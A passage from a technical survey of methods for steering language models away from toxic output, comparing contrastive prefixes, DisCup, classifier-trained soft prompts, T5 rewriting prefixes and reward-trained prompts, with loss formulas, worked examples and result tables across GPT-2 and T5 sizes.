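A small model works poorly for steering a large one in DetoxiGen but works best in the experiments of Wingate and colleagues, because the two methods make different comparisons. Wingate and colleagues compared a polite and a toxic context within the same steering model. If that model is too small to predict the right surname, it gives the name a low probability after both contexts, and the ratio of the two probabilities hardly changes. DetoxiGen compares the steering model with the model that writes the text, so it treats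 gaps in the small model's knowledge as signs of toxicity.

Results from DExperts suggest that training the source of toxicity does not make small models bad at steering. Like DetoxiGen, DExperts trains on toxic comments from the Jigsaw dataset, but like Wingate and colleagues' method, it compares two steering models of the same size with each other. Its small experts did no worse than its large ones. With GPT-2 Large writing the text, Liu and colleagues measured an expected maximum toxicity of 0.302 with small experts, 0.307 with medium ones and 0.314 with large ones. DExperts also lowered the toxicity of GPT-3 Ada, a separate OpenAI model, from 0.525 to 0.293, although the experts came from GPT-2 Large and the program had access to only the 100 most probable tokens at each step.

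So the disagreement is probably about where the contrast comes from, not about which size of model represents toxicity best. Neither group ran a direct test, which would put the toxic prompt on a small model, compare its predictions with and without the prompt, and apply the difference to a large model.

It remains unclear why small models should steer better than large ones, and not just equally well. In DExperts, small experts lower toxicity only slightly more than large ones, and perplexity is higher (38.2 versus 32.4). Small models may lower toxicity a little further because they disturb the text more. Wingate and colleagues report only toxicity for their pairings, so their results can't rule this out.

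The strength settings may have widened the gap between the two sets of results. At ω = 10, the setting Wingate and colleagues used, a word that is 1.2 times as likely after the toxic context as after the polite one keeps 39% of its weight relative to a neutral word. DetoxiGen at α = 5 removes any word that its toxic prompt makes 1.2 times as likely. A large model that reacts only weakly to a toxic prompt would therefore seem to provide poor contrast under Wingate and colleagues' rule and adequate contrast under DetoxiGen's. Wingate and colleagues found the same pattern at other values of ω. Niu and colleagues tested their pairings only at α = 5, where using a small model to steer GPT-2 XL reduced fluency very little and a higher setting might have been tolerable.

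## Soft prompts trained on a discriminator's choice of tokens

DetoxiGen runs the model twice for every token. A soft prompt trained only on non-toxic text needs one run per token, but it works poorly because its training gives no signal about what to avoid. Two methods from 2022, contrastive prefixes and DisCup, add that signal during training, so generation still takes one run per token. Both reduced toxicity much more than training on non-toxic text alone, but neither has been compared across model sizes.

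### Why non-toxic text is not enough

Plain prompt tuning trains the soft prompt to raise the probability of each next word in the training texts. Suppose the next word in a harmless comment is "people", and the model gives it a probability of 0.20 and some slur 0.01. If the soft prompt removed the slur and spread its probability proportionally over the other words, "people" would rise to about 0.202 and the loss would fall by 0.01. If the prompt instead matched the usual style and subjects of the comments and raised "people" to 0.30, the loss would fall by 0.41. In this invented example, imitating the style lowers the loss about forty times as much as removing the slur.

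In *DisCup*, Zhang and Song (2022) trained a soft prompt for GPT-2 Large on positive movie reviews and used it to continue sentences from ordinary web pages. The continuations often imitated the reviews' subject matter, and about 70% contained one of ten movie words, such as "film" or "director". In one, a sentence about a team turned into a remark about a movie's budget.

A further problem with toxicity is that about 90% of the comments in the Jigsaw dataset that Zhang and Song used are non-toxic, so a prompt that imitates the non-toxic ones is close to one that imitates online comments in general.

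### Contrastive prefixes

Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, use prefix tuning on GPT-2 medium to train two prefixes together, one for toxic text and one for non-toxic text. Each prefix has 10 positions and consists of 491,520 numbers.

Write x for a training comment, y for its class and ȳ for the other class. The loss is

L = 0.8 L_LM + 0.2 L_d, with

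L_LM = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₍<t₎, y) and

L_d = − log [ p(x | y) / ( p(x | y) + p(x | ȳ) ) ].

L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss, and training on it alone would be plain prefix tuning. L_d compares how probable the whole comment is after each of the two prefixes. The fraction in brackets gives the probability that the comment belongs to its own class. It works like the fraction in Wingate and colleagues' decoding rule, but Qian and colleagues need it only in training.

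If the two prefixes are identical, the fraction is 0.5 and L_d is about 0.69. If the correct prefix instead makes each token of a 20-token comment 5% more likely than the other prefix does, the whole comment is 1.05²⁰, or 2.65, times as likely, and L_d falls to 0.32. At 20% per token, L_d falls to 0.03, so training stops pushing the prefixes apart once they clearly differ.

Every toxic comment now also trains the non-toxic prefix to make that comment less likely. Learning the style that both classes share doesn't lower L_d, because it makes the comment more likely after both prefixes. L_LM is still needed, because L_d alone could be low even if both prefixes produced gibberish, as long as one made the comment more likely than the other did.

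Qian and colleagues tested the non-toxic prefix on 203 openings that RealToxicityPrompts lists as challenging, leaving out any with a toxicity score above 0.5. They had the model generate 20 continuations of each opening and used GPT-2 Large to measure the continuations' perplexity.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 37.2 |
| Written prompt, "This is a non-toxic comment:" | 62.3% | 39.0 |
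| Plain prefix tuning | 51.7% | 78.7 |
| Contrastive prefixes, all training comments | 21.7% | 85.3 |
| Contrastive prefixes, 1,000 comments per class | 31.1% | 69.2 |
| Contrastive prefixes, 24 comments per class | 18.8% | 95.3 |
| Contrastive prefixes, no labels | 17.6% | 100.2 |
| PPLM | 30.0% | 148.5 |
| GeDi | 20.5% | 166.0 |

Plain prefix tuning lowered toxicity by only 10%, while the contrastive version lowered it by 62%. Most of the loss in fluency came from plain tuning, which more than doubled perplexity. Adding L_d raised perplexity by only another 8%. The written prompt made the output slightly more toxic, as Schick and colleagues would have predicted for a prompt that says what the text is not.

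Surprisingly, training on 24 comments per class reduced toxicity more than training on the full dataset. Among the four contrastive versions, lower toxicity always comes with higher perplexity, so the small training set may have produced a stronger and more disruptive prefix. High perplexity alone doesn't lower toxicity, though, since plain prefix tuning also has high perplexity and its output remains toxic.

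In the version without labels, a second network sorts the comments into two groups, and an extra loss pushes the groups apart. The researchers then check by hand which prefix produces non-toxic text. Without the extra loss, toxicity was 60.1%, slightly higher than with no steering.

Qian and colleagues argue that contrast matters so much here because the model must avoid certain words in certain contexts, which plain prefix tuning can't teach. This need can't be the whole explanation, because adding L_d also helped when they steered GPT-2 medium towards one of 14 encyclopedia topics, where nothing had to be avoided. The share of on-topic texts rose from 56.5% to 90.3%, which they attribute to the number of topics. Contrast may help whenever the texts of different classes are alike in most other respects.

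Qian and colleagues also don't say whether their toxicity percentages are shares of toxic continuations or average scores, and they used human raters only for sentiment and topic. *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* (2023) later tested the method on GPT-2 medium, though not for toxicity, and found smaller gains over plain prefix tuning. Accuracy rose from 71.9% to 78.7% for sentiment and from 84.8% to 85.8% for topic.

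### Unlikelihood training

L_d judges a comment as a whole, so it doesn't single out the words that make the comment toxic. DisCup works on individual tokens and borrows a loss from Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*. Ordinary training raises the probability of the right token. *Unlikelihood training* also lowers the probability of tokens that someone has marked as unwanted. For an unwanted token c, the loss is

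− log( 1 − p(c) ).

The penalty is zero when the token has no chance of appearing, 0.01 at a probability of 0.01, 0.69 at 0.5 and 2.3 at 0.9. It therefore falls mainly on tokens the model is likely to produce.

Welleck and colleagues wanted to stop models from repeating themselves. When their ordinary model always chose the most probable token, 43% of the short word sequences it wrote were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They marked as unwanted the words that had already appeared. In DisCup, a toxicity discriminator marks the unwanted words instead.

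### How DisCup trains a soft prompt

DisCup stands for "discriminator cooperative unlikelihood prompt-tuning". Zhang and Song train 10 vectors at the input of GPT-2 Large, or 12,800 numbers. They first fine-tune GPT-2 small as the discriminator, which estimates how likely a piece of text is to be non-toxic. The procedure then goes through the training texts and does the following at each position:

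1. The frozen GPT-2 Large reads the text so far, without the soft prompt. The 110 tokens it considers most probable become the candidates.
2. The discriminator reads the text so far with each candidate c added and returns d(c), the probability that the result is non-toxic.
3. The program turns these scores into two sets of weights, s(c) ∝ exp( d(c)/α ) for wanted tokens and s′(c) ∝ exp( (1 − d(c))/α ) for unwanted ones. Each set adds up to 1. The temperature α is 0.01.
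4. GPT-2 Large predicts the next token again, this time with the soft prompt **P** in front, and the program computes the loss

L = − Σ s(c) log p(c | **P**, x₍<t₎) − Σ s′(c) log( 1 − p(c | **P**, x₍<t₎) ),

with both sums running over the candidates. Backpropagation then adjusts the soft prompt. (During training, a small auxiliary network produces the vectors, which makes the process more stable.)

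The loss does not depend on the word that actually comes next in the training text. The texts only supply contexts, so the prompt is less likely to learn their subject matter, and toxic texts are as usable as harmless ones. After DisCup was trained on movie reviews, only about 3% of its continuations contained a movie word.

Here is one step for the text "My neighbour is such a", with invented numbers and four candidates instead of 110. The last column shows probabilities the soft prompt might produce after some training.

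| Candidate | Probability before | Non-toxic score d | Wanted weight s | Unwanted weight s′ | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.20 |
| nice | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.30 |
| gentle | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.20 |
| jerk | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |

The likelihood part of the loss falls from 3.05 to 1.51, and the unlikelihood part falls from 0.16 to 0.02. Most of the improvement comes from making "gentle" more likely rather than making "jerk" less likely.

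"Gentle" gets two thirds of the weight, although the model gave it a low probability and its discriminator score is barely higher than that of "nice". At α = 0.01, a token whose score is 0.01 higher than another's gets 2.7 times the weight. The model's probabilities determine which tokens become candidates but don't affect their weights, so an unusual word can become the main target, which hurts fluency. Zhang and Song found that using more candidates lowered toxicity but raised perplexity. They attribute the loss of fluency to the improbable words in a longer list.

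The unwanted weights have a similar flaw, because they add up to 1 even if every candidate is harmless. For example, if four candidates had non-toxic scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, the last would receive 64% of the unwanted weight.

The discriminator also looks only one token ahead. A word such as "piece" may seem harmless even if the model is about to make it part of an insult. A classifier applied to the whole continuation would detect the insult, and other researchers have trained soft prompts by backpropagating through such a classifier.

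### Results on toxicity

For the toxicity experiment, Zhang and Song trained DisCup on 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic comments. They trained a plain soft prompt of the same length on all 1.4 million non-toxic comments. GPT-2 Large then continued 10,000 non-toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the average toxicity of the continuations, as scored by the Perspective API.

| Method | Average toxicity | Perplexity |
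|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt tuning | 0.108 | 27.40 |
| DisCup without unlikelihood | 0.066 | 39.84 |
| DisCup | 0.064 | 39.82 |
| Discriminator applied during generation | 0.062 | 354.78 |
| DExperts | 0.086 | 49.71 |
| DAPT | 0.089 | 47.03 |
| GeDi | 0.091 | 56.94 |
| PPLM | 0.121 | 48.02 |

DisCup's output was 41% less toxic than that of plain prompt tuning, even though it trained on less than a hundredth as many comments. Almost all of the gain comes from the discriminator's choice of wanted tokens. Unlikelihood training contributes 0.002 of the 0.044 reduction in toxicity, which is too little to show that it helps.

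Zhang and Song's analysis of a simplified case, with one wanted and one unwanted token, suggests why. Since probabilities add up to 1, raising the wanted token already pushes the unwanted one down, and the unlikelihood loss only doubles that push. The loss made more difference to sentiment, where it raised the share of negative openings that DisCup continued positively from 50% to 65%. The penalty is largest for likely words, and negative words are probably quite likely after a negative opening, while most toxic words are already rare after a harmless one.

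The lower toxicity comes with a 45% rise in perplexity compared with plain prompt tuning. Some of that difference may be because the plain prompt has little effect. Zhang and Song measured perplexity with GPT-2 Large, the same model that wrote the text, so a prompt with no effect would score well. They don't report the toxicity of unsteered GPT-2 Large, so it's unclear whether plain prompt tuning reduced toxicity in their test.

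The comparison with DExperts and the other earlier methods is less reliable. Zhang and Song reused text that Liu and colleagues had generated with nucleus sampling, but let DisCup and the plain prompt choose only from the 10 most probable tokens. In their sentiment test, widening DisCup's choice from 10 tokens to 50 raised perplexity from 48.0 to 92.5. DisCup's apparent advantage in fluency over DExperts could therefore come from the difference in sampling.

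Sampling is unlikely to explain the much larger gap in perplexity between DisCup and the discriminator applied during generation. The latter chose from 70 tokens and had nine times DisCup's perplexity, with almost the same toxicity. Training a soft prompt on the discriminator's choices seems to keep most of the reduction in toxicity while avoiding most of the increase in perplexity. DisCup is also faster than DExperts, taking 0.94 seconds to generate 20 tokens compared with 2.54, while plain GPT-2 Large took 0.78.

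Soft prompts of about 10 vectors were enough, and much longer ones did worse. Zhang and Song attribute this to longer prompts being harder to train. Wang and colleagues also got their worst result from their longest prefix.

### Tests by other researchers

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) supply the missing baseline in *DESTEIN*, where they ran DisCup on GPT-2 Large as a comparison for their own method, which adds a "non-toxic" direction to the model's attention outputs. DisCup lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.557 to 0.300 and toxicity probability from 0.567 to 0.208. Perplexity rose 90%, from 27.3 to 51.9.

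This confirms that DisCup works, but not that it beats DExperts, which reached a lower toxicity probability (0.089) at a higher perplexity (74.4) in the same test. *LiFi* (2024), which proposes another way to control generated text, describes prefix methods in general as efficient but weak. That description fits DisCup's result here better than it fits contrastive prefixes, which nearly matched GeDi in the test by Qian and colleagues.

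Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, reran twelve systems on the same inputs and scored them with several classifiers instead of one. Most did worse than originally reported, but DisCup still produced the requested sentiment 91.5% of the time, second only to a method based on prefix tuning. Lorandi and Belz did not test toxicity.

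### What follows about model size

Qian and colleagues used only GPT-2 medium, with 345 million parameters. Zhang and Song steered only GPT-2 Large, with 774 million, and used GPT-2 small as the discriminator. Li and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters but did not run DisCup on the larger ones. Neither method therefore has results across a series of model sizes, and the papers by Qian and colleagues and by Zhang and Song differ too much in their openings, measures and prompts to be combined into such a series.

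These results help explain why prefix tuning worked poorly for Wang and colleagues at 1.3 billion parameters. They used the same recipe that barely worked on GPT-2 medium, so their result doesn't necessarily mean that prefixes can do little in a model of that size.

A larger base model might lose less fluency with DisCup. Zhang and Song warn that a poor base model produces awkward candidates, which the soft prompt then learns to generate. A better model should offer more natural alternatives to a toxic word. The discriminator need not grow with the base model, at least over this range of sizes, since GPT-2 small scored the tokens for GPT-2 Large, which has about six times as many parameters.

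It is harder to predict whether toxicity itself would fall further. Lester and colleagues found that larger models need fewer learned vectors to do a task well, which suggests that 10 vectors might achieve more in a larger model. But DetoxiGen's trained prompt had less effect on Llama-2-70B than on the smaller Llama-2 models. A direct test would be to train DisCup on all four sizes of GPT-2 with the same discriminator and compare the results at the same relative rise in perplexity.

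## Soft prompts trained through a classifier in GPT-2, and rewriting prompts in T5

DisCup's discriminator looks only one token ahead, so it can miss an insult that takes several words. In *Plug and Play with Prompts*, Ajwani, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained soft prompts for GPT-2 with a classifier that reads the whole continuation. These prompts controlled larger models better, but they tested the effect of model size only for sentiment and formality. In *You Only Prompt Once*, He, Zannettou and colleagues (2023) compared model sizes on toxicity, and their largest model usually did best. However, their prompts make T5 rewrite a toxic sentence instead of continuing an opening.

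### Sending the classifier's error back to the prompt

Ajwani and colleagues put a soft prompt of 30 learned vectors (38,400 numbers) in front of the input to GPT-2 Large, which then continues an opening for a fixed number of tokens. GPT-2 small, with an added classification layer, judges the style of the opening and continuation together. For toxicity, the researchers first trained this classifier on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from Jigsaw. The classifier's loss is high when it finds the wrong style, and the researchers backpropagate this loss through both models to update only the soft prompt. PPLM, which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) introduced, also follows a classifier's gradients, but during generation instead of beforehand.

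Choosing a token blocks the gradient needed to train the soft prompt. Suppose GPT-2 gives "jerk" a probability of 0.50 and "friend" 0.30, and the program picks the most probable token. If a small change to the soft prompt lowers "jerk" to 0.49, the program still picks "jerk", so the text and the classifier's loss stay the same. The gradient is therefore zero, and backpropagation can't be used to improve the prompt.

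Ajwani and colleagues get round this by replacing the choice with a weighted average of all the tokens in the vocabulary. Token i gets the weight

vⁱ = exp( oⁱ/τ ) / Σⱼ exp( oʲ/τ ),

where oⁱ is the model's raw score for the token and τ (tau) is a number called the temperature. The program multiplies each token's embedding by its weight and adds up the results. At τ = 1, the weights are the model's ordinary probabilities. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight goes to the most probable token. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, τ = 0.1 gives weights of about 0.994, 0.006 and 0.0001. The average is then almost the same as the first token's embedding, but it still shifts slightly when the probabilities change, so the gradient gets through.

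A temperature that is too high gives the classifier blends of several words, which never occur in real text, but one that is too low makes the gradient disappear again. At τ = 0.01, the second token in this example would have a weight below 10⁻²², so a small change in its probability would have no noticeable effect. Ajwani and colleagues do not give the temperature they used.

GPT-2 Large reads each averaged embedding as its next input, so the gradient also reflects how an early word affects later ones. The classifier reads the same continuation, but its embeddings have fewer dimensions, so the program applies the same weights to the classifier's own embedding table. This works only if the two models share a vocabulary, so that each position in both tables stands for the same token. All GPT-2 models share one, but many existing toxicity classifiers use other vocabularies. The Perspective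 API is also unsuitable because it returns a score but no gradient.

### Keeping the output fluent

When Ajwani and colleagues trained the soft prompt on the classifier's loss alone, it soon learned to produce incoherent text that the classifier accepted. They therefore added a *fluency loss*, which compares the model's predictions with and without the soft prompt. The full loss is

L = L_class + λ × (1/n) Σₜ H(p₀, p_P), with H(p₀, p_P) = − Σ p₀(x) log p_P(x).

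L_class is the classifier's loss, n is the number of generated tokens, and p₀ and p_P are the probability distributions at position t without and with the soft prompt. H is the cross-entropy, which grows when the soft prompt makes words improbable that were likely without it. The paper doesn't specify which of the two distributions is the target, so the formula follows the usual convention. A λ of 0.15 worked best of eight values between 0.05 and 0.5 in a test on film reviews, and the researchers used it for toxicity too.

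An example with invented numbers shows how the two parts work together. Without the soft prompt, the model continues "My brother is a" with "teacher" (probability 0.50), "jerk" (0.30) or "nurse" (0.20). The soft prompt could leave these probabilities unchanged, lower "jerk" to 0.01, or give a nonsense word 0.97 and the three real words 0.01 each.

| | Classifier's probability of "non-toxic" | Classifier's loss | Cross-entropy | Total at λ = 0.15 |
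|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1.03 | 0.67 |
| "Jerk" lowered to 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.81 | 0.32 |
| Nonsense word | 0.999 | 0.001 | 4.61 | 0.69 |

The nonsense word has the lowest classifier loss, so it would be the best option without the fluency loss. With the fluency loss, it is worse than no change, and lowering "jerk" is best.

The experiments on GPT-2 Large show the same effect. Ajwani and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2 Large itself and used a separate classifier to count how many continuations had the desired style.

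| Task | Perplexity, no soft prompt | Perplexity, no fluency loss | Perplexity, with fluency loss | Desired style, no fluency loss | Desired style, with fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (film reviews) | 12.5 | 60.3 | 25.0 | 35% | 61% |
| Sentiment (Yelp reviews) | 11.7 | 81.7 | 20.6 | 42% | 57% |
| Formality | 7.9 | 64.9 | 24.9 | 77% | 82% |
| Toxicity | 9.8 | 96.6 | 26.2 | 45% | 59% |

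The fluency loss cut perplexity by 58% to 75%. It also improved control in every task, even though it pulls the output back towards that of the unsteered model. This is probably because, without the loss, prompts could produce nonsense that scored well on the training classifier but not on the separate one. Any method that optimises text against a classifier risks producing such nonsense.

The anchor could be more precise. As Ajwani and colleagues describe the procedure, the model without the soft prompt writes its own continuation. Once the two texts diverge, the loss compares predictions for words in different sentences, for example the fifth word of each. It can therefore penalise a harmless sentence merely for being different. Running the original model on the prompted model's text would avoid this, because both sets of predictions would then be based on the same preceding words.

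### Results on toxicity

Ajwani and colleagues had GPT-4 write 544 openings that resemble the comments in the Jigsaw dataset. They trained the soft prompt on 480 of these and tested it on the other 64. The table shows their toxicity results. "Best of three" means the program generated three continuations and kept one.

| Method | Desired style | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 9.8 |
| None, best of three | 59.9% | 25.5 |
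| Written instruction | 30.2% | 14.3 |
| Five written examples | 36.5% | 26.4 |
| PPLM | 61.5% | 25.3 |
| GeDi | 80.2% | 59.5 |
| Soft prompt | 58.9% | 26.2 |
| Soft prompt, best of three | 79.2% | 25.8 |

The paper does not specify whether the desired style is toxic or non-toxic. If it is toxic, unsteered GPT-2 Large wrote toxic text 24% of the time, and the soft prompt made toxic text much more frequent. If it is non-toxic, the unsteered model wrote toxic text 76% of the time. That rate is high but possible, since openings that imitate abusive comments tend to lead to abusive continuations.

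It seems more likely that the researchers steered the model towards toxic text. In all four tasks, the unsteered model produced the desired style less than half the time, which suggests that they picked targets it rarely meets by itself. They also support their claim that the method reduces toxicity with examples of its output, not with these percentages. If this reading is right, the table provides little evidence about detoxification, because success in one direction does not guarantee success in the other, as we saw with the instructions for Falcon-7B-instruct.

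Ajwani and colleagues print two chosen pairs of continuations, which cannot show how often the method works. Each pair has an abusive original and a version generated with a soft prompt trained for non-toxic text. One of the new versions advises people to be more careful with their words. The other, "you need to shut the game now, the game is over", contains no abuse but barely makes sense.

The table allows a comparison between methods, whichever direction the score measures. A single continuation with the soft prompt has the desired style far more often than one with a written instruction or written examples. The soft prompt does about as well as PPLM, at about the same perplexity. GeDi gives more control, but its perplexity is more than twice as high.

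With three continuations to choose from, the soft prompt does almost as well as GeDi, but most of the other methods presumably had only one attempt, so this comparison favours the soft prompt. Ajwani and colleagues write that they kept the continuation with the best perplexity and variety of words, neither of which has much to do with toxicity. Yet for the model without a soft prompt, selection raised the share with the desired style from 24% to 60%. That is close to the 56% (1 − 0.76³) expected if an opening counted as a success whenever at least one of three independent continuations had the style, so style may also have influenced the selection.

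Perplexity also rose, from 9.8 to 25.5, although selection should have lowered it. The program may have sampled more freely in the best-of-three runs than in the single run, so the fairest comparison is between the two best-of-three results. There, the soft prompt raises the share from 60% to 79% with almost no change in perplexity.

### More control in larger models, but not tested on toxicity

To test the effect of model size, Ajwani and colleagues trained soft prompts on all four GPT-2 models, from 117 million to 1.558 billion parameters. They used 4,800 general openings for training, each with a subject and a verb, and another 320 for testing. Control over both sentiment and formality improved with model size. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the figures.

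Two other methods steered the same four models away from toxic text. Wingate and colleagues' contrast between a polite and a toxic context became weaker as the models got larger, and Niu and colleagues' DetoxiGen worked about equally well at every size. The rising trend for sentiment and formality therefore can't be a general property of GPT-2. It may come from training through a classifier, or from the attributes themselves. A more capable model should be better at finding something positive to say that fits the opening, whereas avoiding an insult takes less skill because almost any other sentence will do.

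Larger models may also have done better partly because their soft prompts had more parameters to train. GPT-2 XL is about twice as wide as GPT-2 small, so the same number of vectors contains about twice as many trained parameters. In the same set of experiments, control over GPT-2 Large rose steadily as Ajwani and colleagues lengthened the prompt from 25 to 150 vectors. A comparison with an equal number of trained parameters could separate the effect of model size from that of prompt size.

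On the small datasets, prompts of 30 vectors worked best among lengths up to 80. DisCup needed only about 10 vectors. The best length probably depends on both the amount of training text and the method.

### Rewriting instead of continuing

Prompts can also help a model rewrite existing toxic text. He and colleagues trained T5 models to reword toxic sentences while keeping their meaning, for example turning "what a chicken crap excuse for a reason" into "what a bad excuse for a reason". A website could use such a model to suggest milder wording to users, and a developer could apply it to another model's output. But He and colleagues tested only sentences from existing datasets.

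The rewriting prompts in T5 use prefix tuning, which adds learned vectors in every layer, because it worked better for this task than prompt tuning, which adds them only at the input. Each training example pairs a toxic sentence with a polite version written by a person. Training raises the probability of the polite version given the original, and uses no discriminator or other penalty for toxicity.

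This is the same kind of loss that worked poorly for continuations, where Qian and colleagues' plain prefix lowered toxicity by only 10%. It works better here because the original sentence already determines most of the rewritten one. Suppose the human writer changed one word in a ten-word sentence. After a little training, the model might copy the other nine words with a probability of 0.98 each, for a total loss of 0.18. If it gives the polite replacement a probability of 0.02, that word adds 3.91. About 96% of the loss then comes from the word that replaces the toxic one. In a continuation, most of the loss comes instead from the style and subject of the training text.

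Rewriting also makes model sizes easier to compare. Every model receives the same toxic sentences, so all start from the same level of toxicity, and the human rewrites show roughly how far it can fall. In these respects the task resembles the language-understanding questions on which Lester and colleagues found that soft prompts work better in larger models.

### Results for three sizes of T5

He and colleagues compared T5-Small, T5-Base and T5-Large, which range from under 100 million to almost 800 million parameters. They trained a separate prefix for each model on each of two datasets, Parallel (886 training pairs and 222 test sentences) and ParaDetox (9,551 training pairs and 2,388 test sentences). They scored the rewritten sentences with the Perspective API. The table also includes DetoxBART, a version of the language model BART with all its weights fine-tuned on ParaDetox.

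| Text | Parallel, average toxicity | Parallel, share above 0.7 | ParaDetox, average toxicity | ParaDetox, share above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.755 | 67.6% | 0.775 | 77.8% |
| T5-Small | 0.573 | 46.3% | 0.253 | 8.1% |
| T5-Base | 0.408 | 25.6% | 0.224 | 5.1% |
| T5-Large | 0.396 | 32.9% | 0.213 | 3.7% |
| DetoxBART | 0.242 | 3.6% | 0.180 | 1.3% |
| Human version | 0.178 | 0.9% | 0.166 | 0.0% |

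Average toxicity fell most in T5-Large and least in T5-Small on both datasets. Model size mattered much more on Parallel, the smaller dataset, where the relative reduction was 24% for T5-Small, 46% for T5-Base and 48% for T5-Large. On ParaDetox, the reductions were 67%, 71% and 73%.

The evidence that T5-Large works better than T5-Base is weak on Parallel. Their averages are close, and T5-Large left 73 sentences with a score above 0.7, compared with 57 for T5-Base. With 222 test sentences, even that difference could be chance. On ParaDetox, the share of sentences above 0.7 falls with each increase in model size, and the drop from 8.1% to 3.7% is too large to be chance.

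T5-Small may have done poorly on Parallel because it learned slowly. He and colleagues trained every prefix for five passes over its dataset. For Parallel, that totals fewer than 4,500 examples, less than half of a single pass over ParaDetox. T5-Large had not finished learning after one pass over Parallel either, when the average toxicity was still 0.616. More passes might have helped T5-Small catch up. The larger models' prefixes also had more trained parameters, because those models have more and wider layers.

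The larger models' text was both less toxic and more fluent. Perplexity on ParaDetox fell from 593 for T5-Small to 500 for T5-Base and 405 for T5-Large. (These values are high because the sentences are informal comments, and even the originals have a perplexity of 331.) Improvement on both measures is stronger evidence that larger models do better than lower toxicity alone would be.

### Comparison with DetoxBART and full fine-tuning

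DetoxBART produced less toxic text than any of the T5 models. He and colleagues argue that the learned prefixes preserve meaning and fluency better. On ParaDetox, the BLEU scores are 0.743 for T5-Large and 0.688 for DetoxBART. But BLEU here measures overlap with the toxic original, so a higher score can mean either that a model kept the meaning or that it left the insult in place. A model that changes nothing gets the maximum score of 1.0, while the human versions get 0.633. T5-Small has the highest BLEU of the three T5 models on both datasets and the most toxic output.

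Their evidence for better fluency is also mixed. They say T5-Base has a lower perplexity than DetoxBART on ParaDetox, but in their figures T5-Base has 500 and DetoxBART 438. T5-Large does have a lower perplexity than DetoxBART on ParaDetox, at 405, but a higher one on Parallel, at 285 against 237.

DetoxBART's large lead on Parallel comes mostly from its training data. It was trained on ParaDetox, while the T5 prefixes in the table were trained on the much smaller Parallel training set. When He and colleagues applied the T5-Base prefix trained on ParaDetox to Parallel, average toxicity was 0.251, compared with 0.408 for the prefix trained on Parallel itself, and the share above 0.7 fell from 25.6% to 2.7%. This brings T5-Base level with DetoxBART. The larger training set lowered average toxicity by 0.157, far more than the 0.012 gained by moving from T5-Base to T5-Large.

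He and colleagues also fine-tuned all of T5-Large's weights on Parallel. Average toxicity was slightly higher than with the learned prefix (0.437 compared with 0.396), and so was BLEU (0.795 compared with 0.754). They take the higher BLEU as a sign of more fluent text, but fine-tuning may have changed less of each sentence. The comparison covers one model and one small dataset, so it doesn't establish whether the gap between the two methods closes with model size.

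### What stays toxic

The weakness of learning from similar pairs is that a model can get most of each answer right by copying. He and colleagues examined the 88 rewritten ParaDetox sentences that still scored above 0.7. In 52 of them, the model had copied the original unchanged. Another 27 were milder than the original but still hostile, such as one suggesting that someone deserved a slap on the head. Six came from sentences that the human writer had not changed either.

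Odd spellings caused less trouble. When the researchers repeated letters or inserted spaces in the toxic words of 100 Parallel sentences, T5-Large's output had an average toxicity of 0.402, compared with 0.357 for the same sentences spelled normally. The altered spellings may also have lowered the Perspective API's scores, which would make the model look more robust than it was.

Larger models may do better partly because they find the toxic words more reliably. He and colleagues tested this separately by training prefixes that make T5 repeat a comment without its toxic words. They scored the results by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of characters marked as toxic that a model found with the share of its choices that were right. T5-Small reached 0.571, T5-Base 0.615 and T5-Large 0.643. This trend matches the one in rewriting, where a model that misses an insult will tend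 to copy it.

Classification of whole texts as toxic or non-toxic did not improve as steadily with model size. With soft prompts at the input, average F1 on five datasets was 0.766 for T5-Small, 0.805 for T5-Base and 0.772 for T5-Large. With a written question in place of the soft prompt, the scores were 0.165, 0.169 and 0.630. T5-Large may have scored higher just because it answered "yes" more often than the smaller models, not because it understood the task better. Half of the texts in each dataset are toxic, so a model that called every text toxic would score 0.667.

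## Soft prompts trained with a toxicity reward

Ajwani and colleagues' training method requires a classifier that supplies gradients and shares GPT-2's vocabulary. Training with a reward requires only a toxicity score. TOLE (2024) trains a soft prompt for GPT-2 Large this way, and its output was less toxic and more fluent than DisCup's. TIDE (2026) uses the score to adjust each input while the model is in use, without any training. Neither method has results across a series of model sizes.

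### Learning from a score alone

The Perspective API gives outside researchers a toxicity score but no gradient. They can still use the score as a reward, usually by subtracting it from 1. Lu and colleagues did this for Quark, and *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) and *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) do the same.

Write π(y) for the probability that the model, with the soft prompt in front, gives to a continuation y, and r(y) for the reward of that continuation. Training tries to raise the average reward, and the gradient of this average is

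∇ E[ r(y) ] = E[ r(y) ∇ log π(y) ].

On the right-hand side, the gradient applies only to the language model's probabilities, which backpropagation can handle, and the reward is a multiplier. The program samples continuations, gets a reward for each, and makes each one more likely in proportion to its reward.

This makes training noisy. Suppose that after "The referee was rather" the model can continue with "unlucky" (probability 0.7, reward 0.50) or "stupid" (probability 0.3, reward 0.31). If the program samples "stupid", the update raises that word's raw score by 0.31 × (1 − 0.3), or 0.217, because the reward is positive. If it samples "unlucky", the update lowers the raw score of "stupid" by 0.50 × 0.3, or 0.15. The average change is 0.3 × 0.217 − 0.7 × 0.15, or about −0.04, so "stupid" becomes less likely over many updates, even though 30% of them raise its score.

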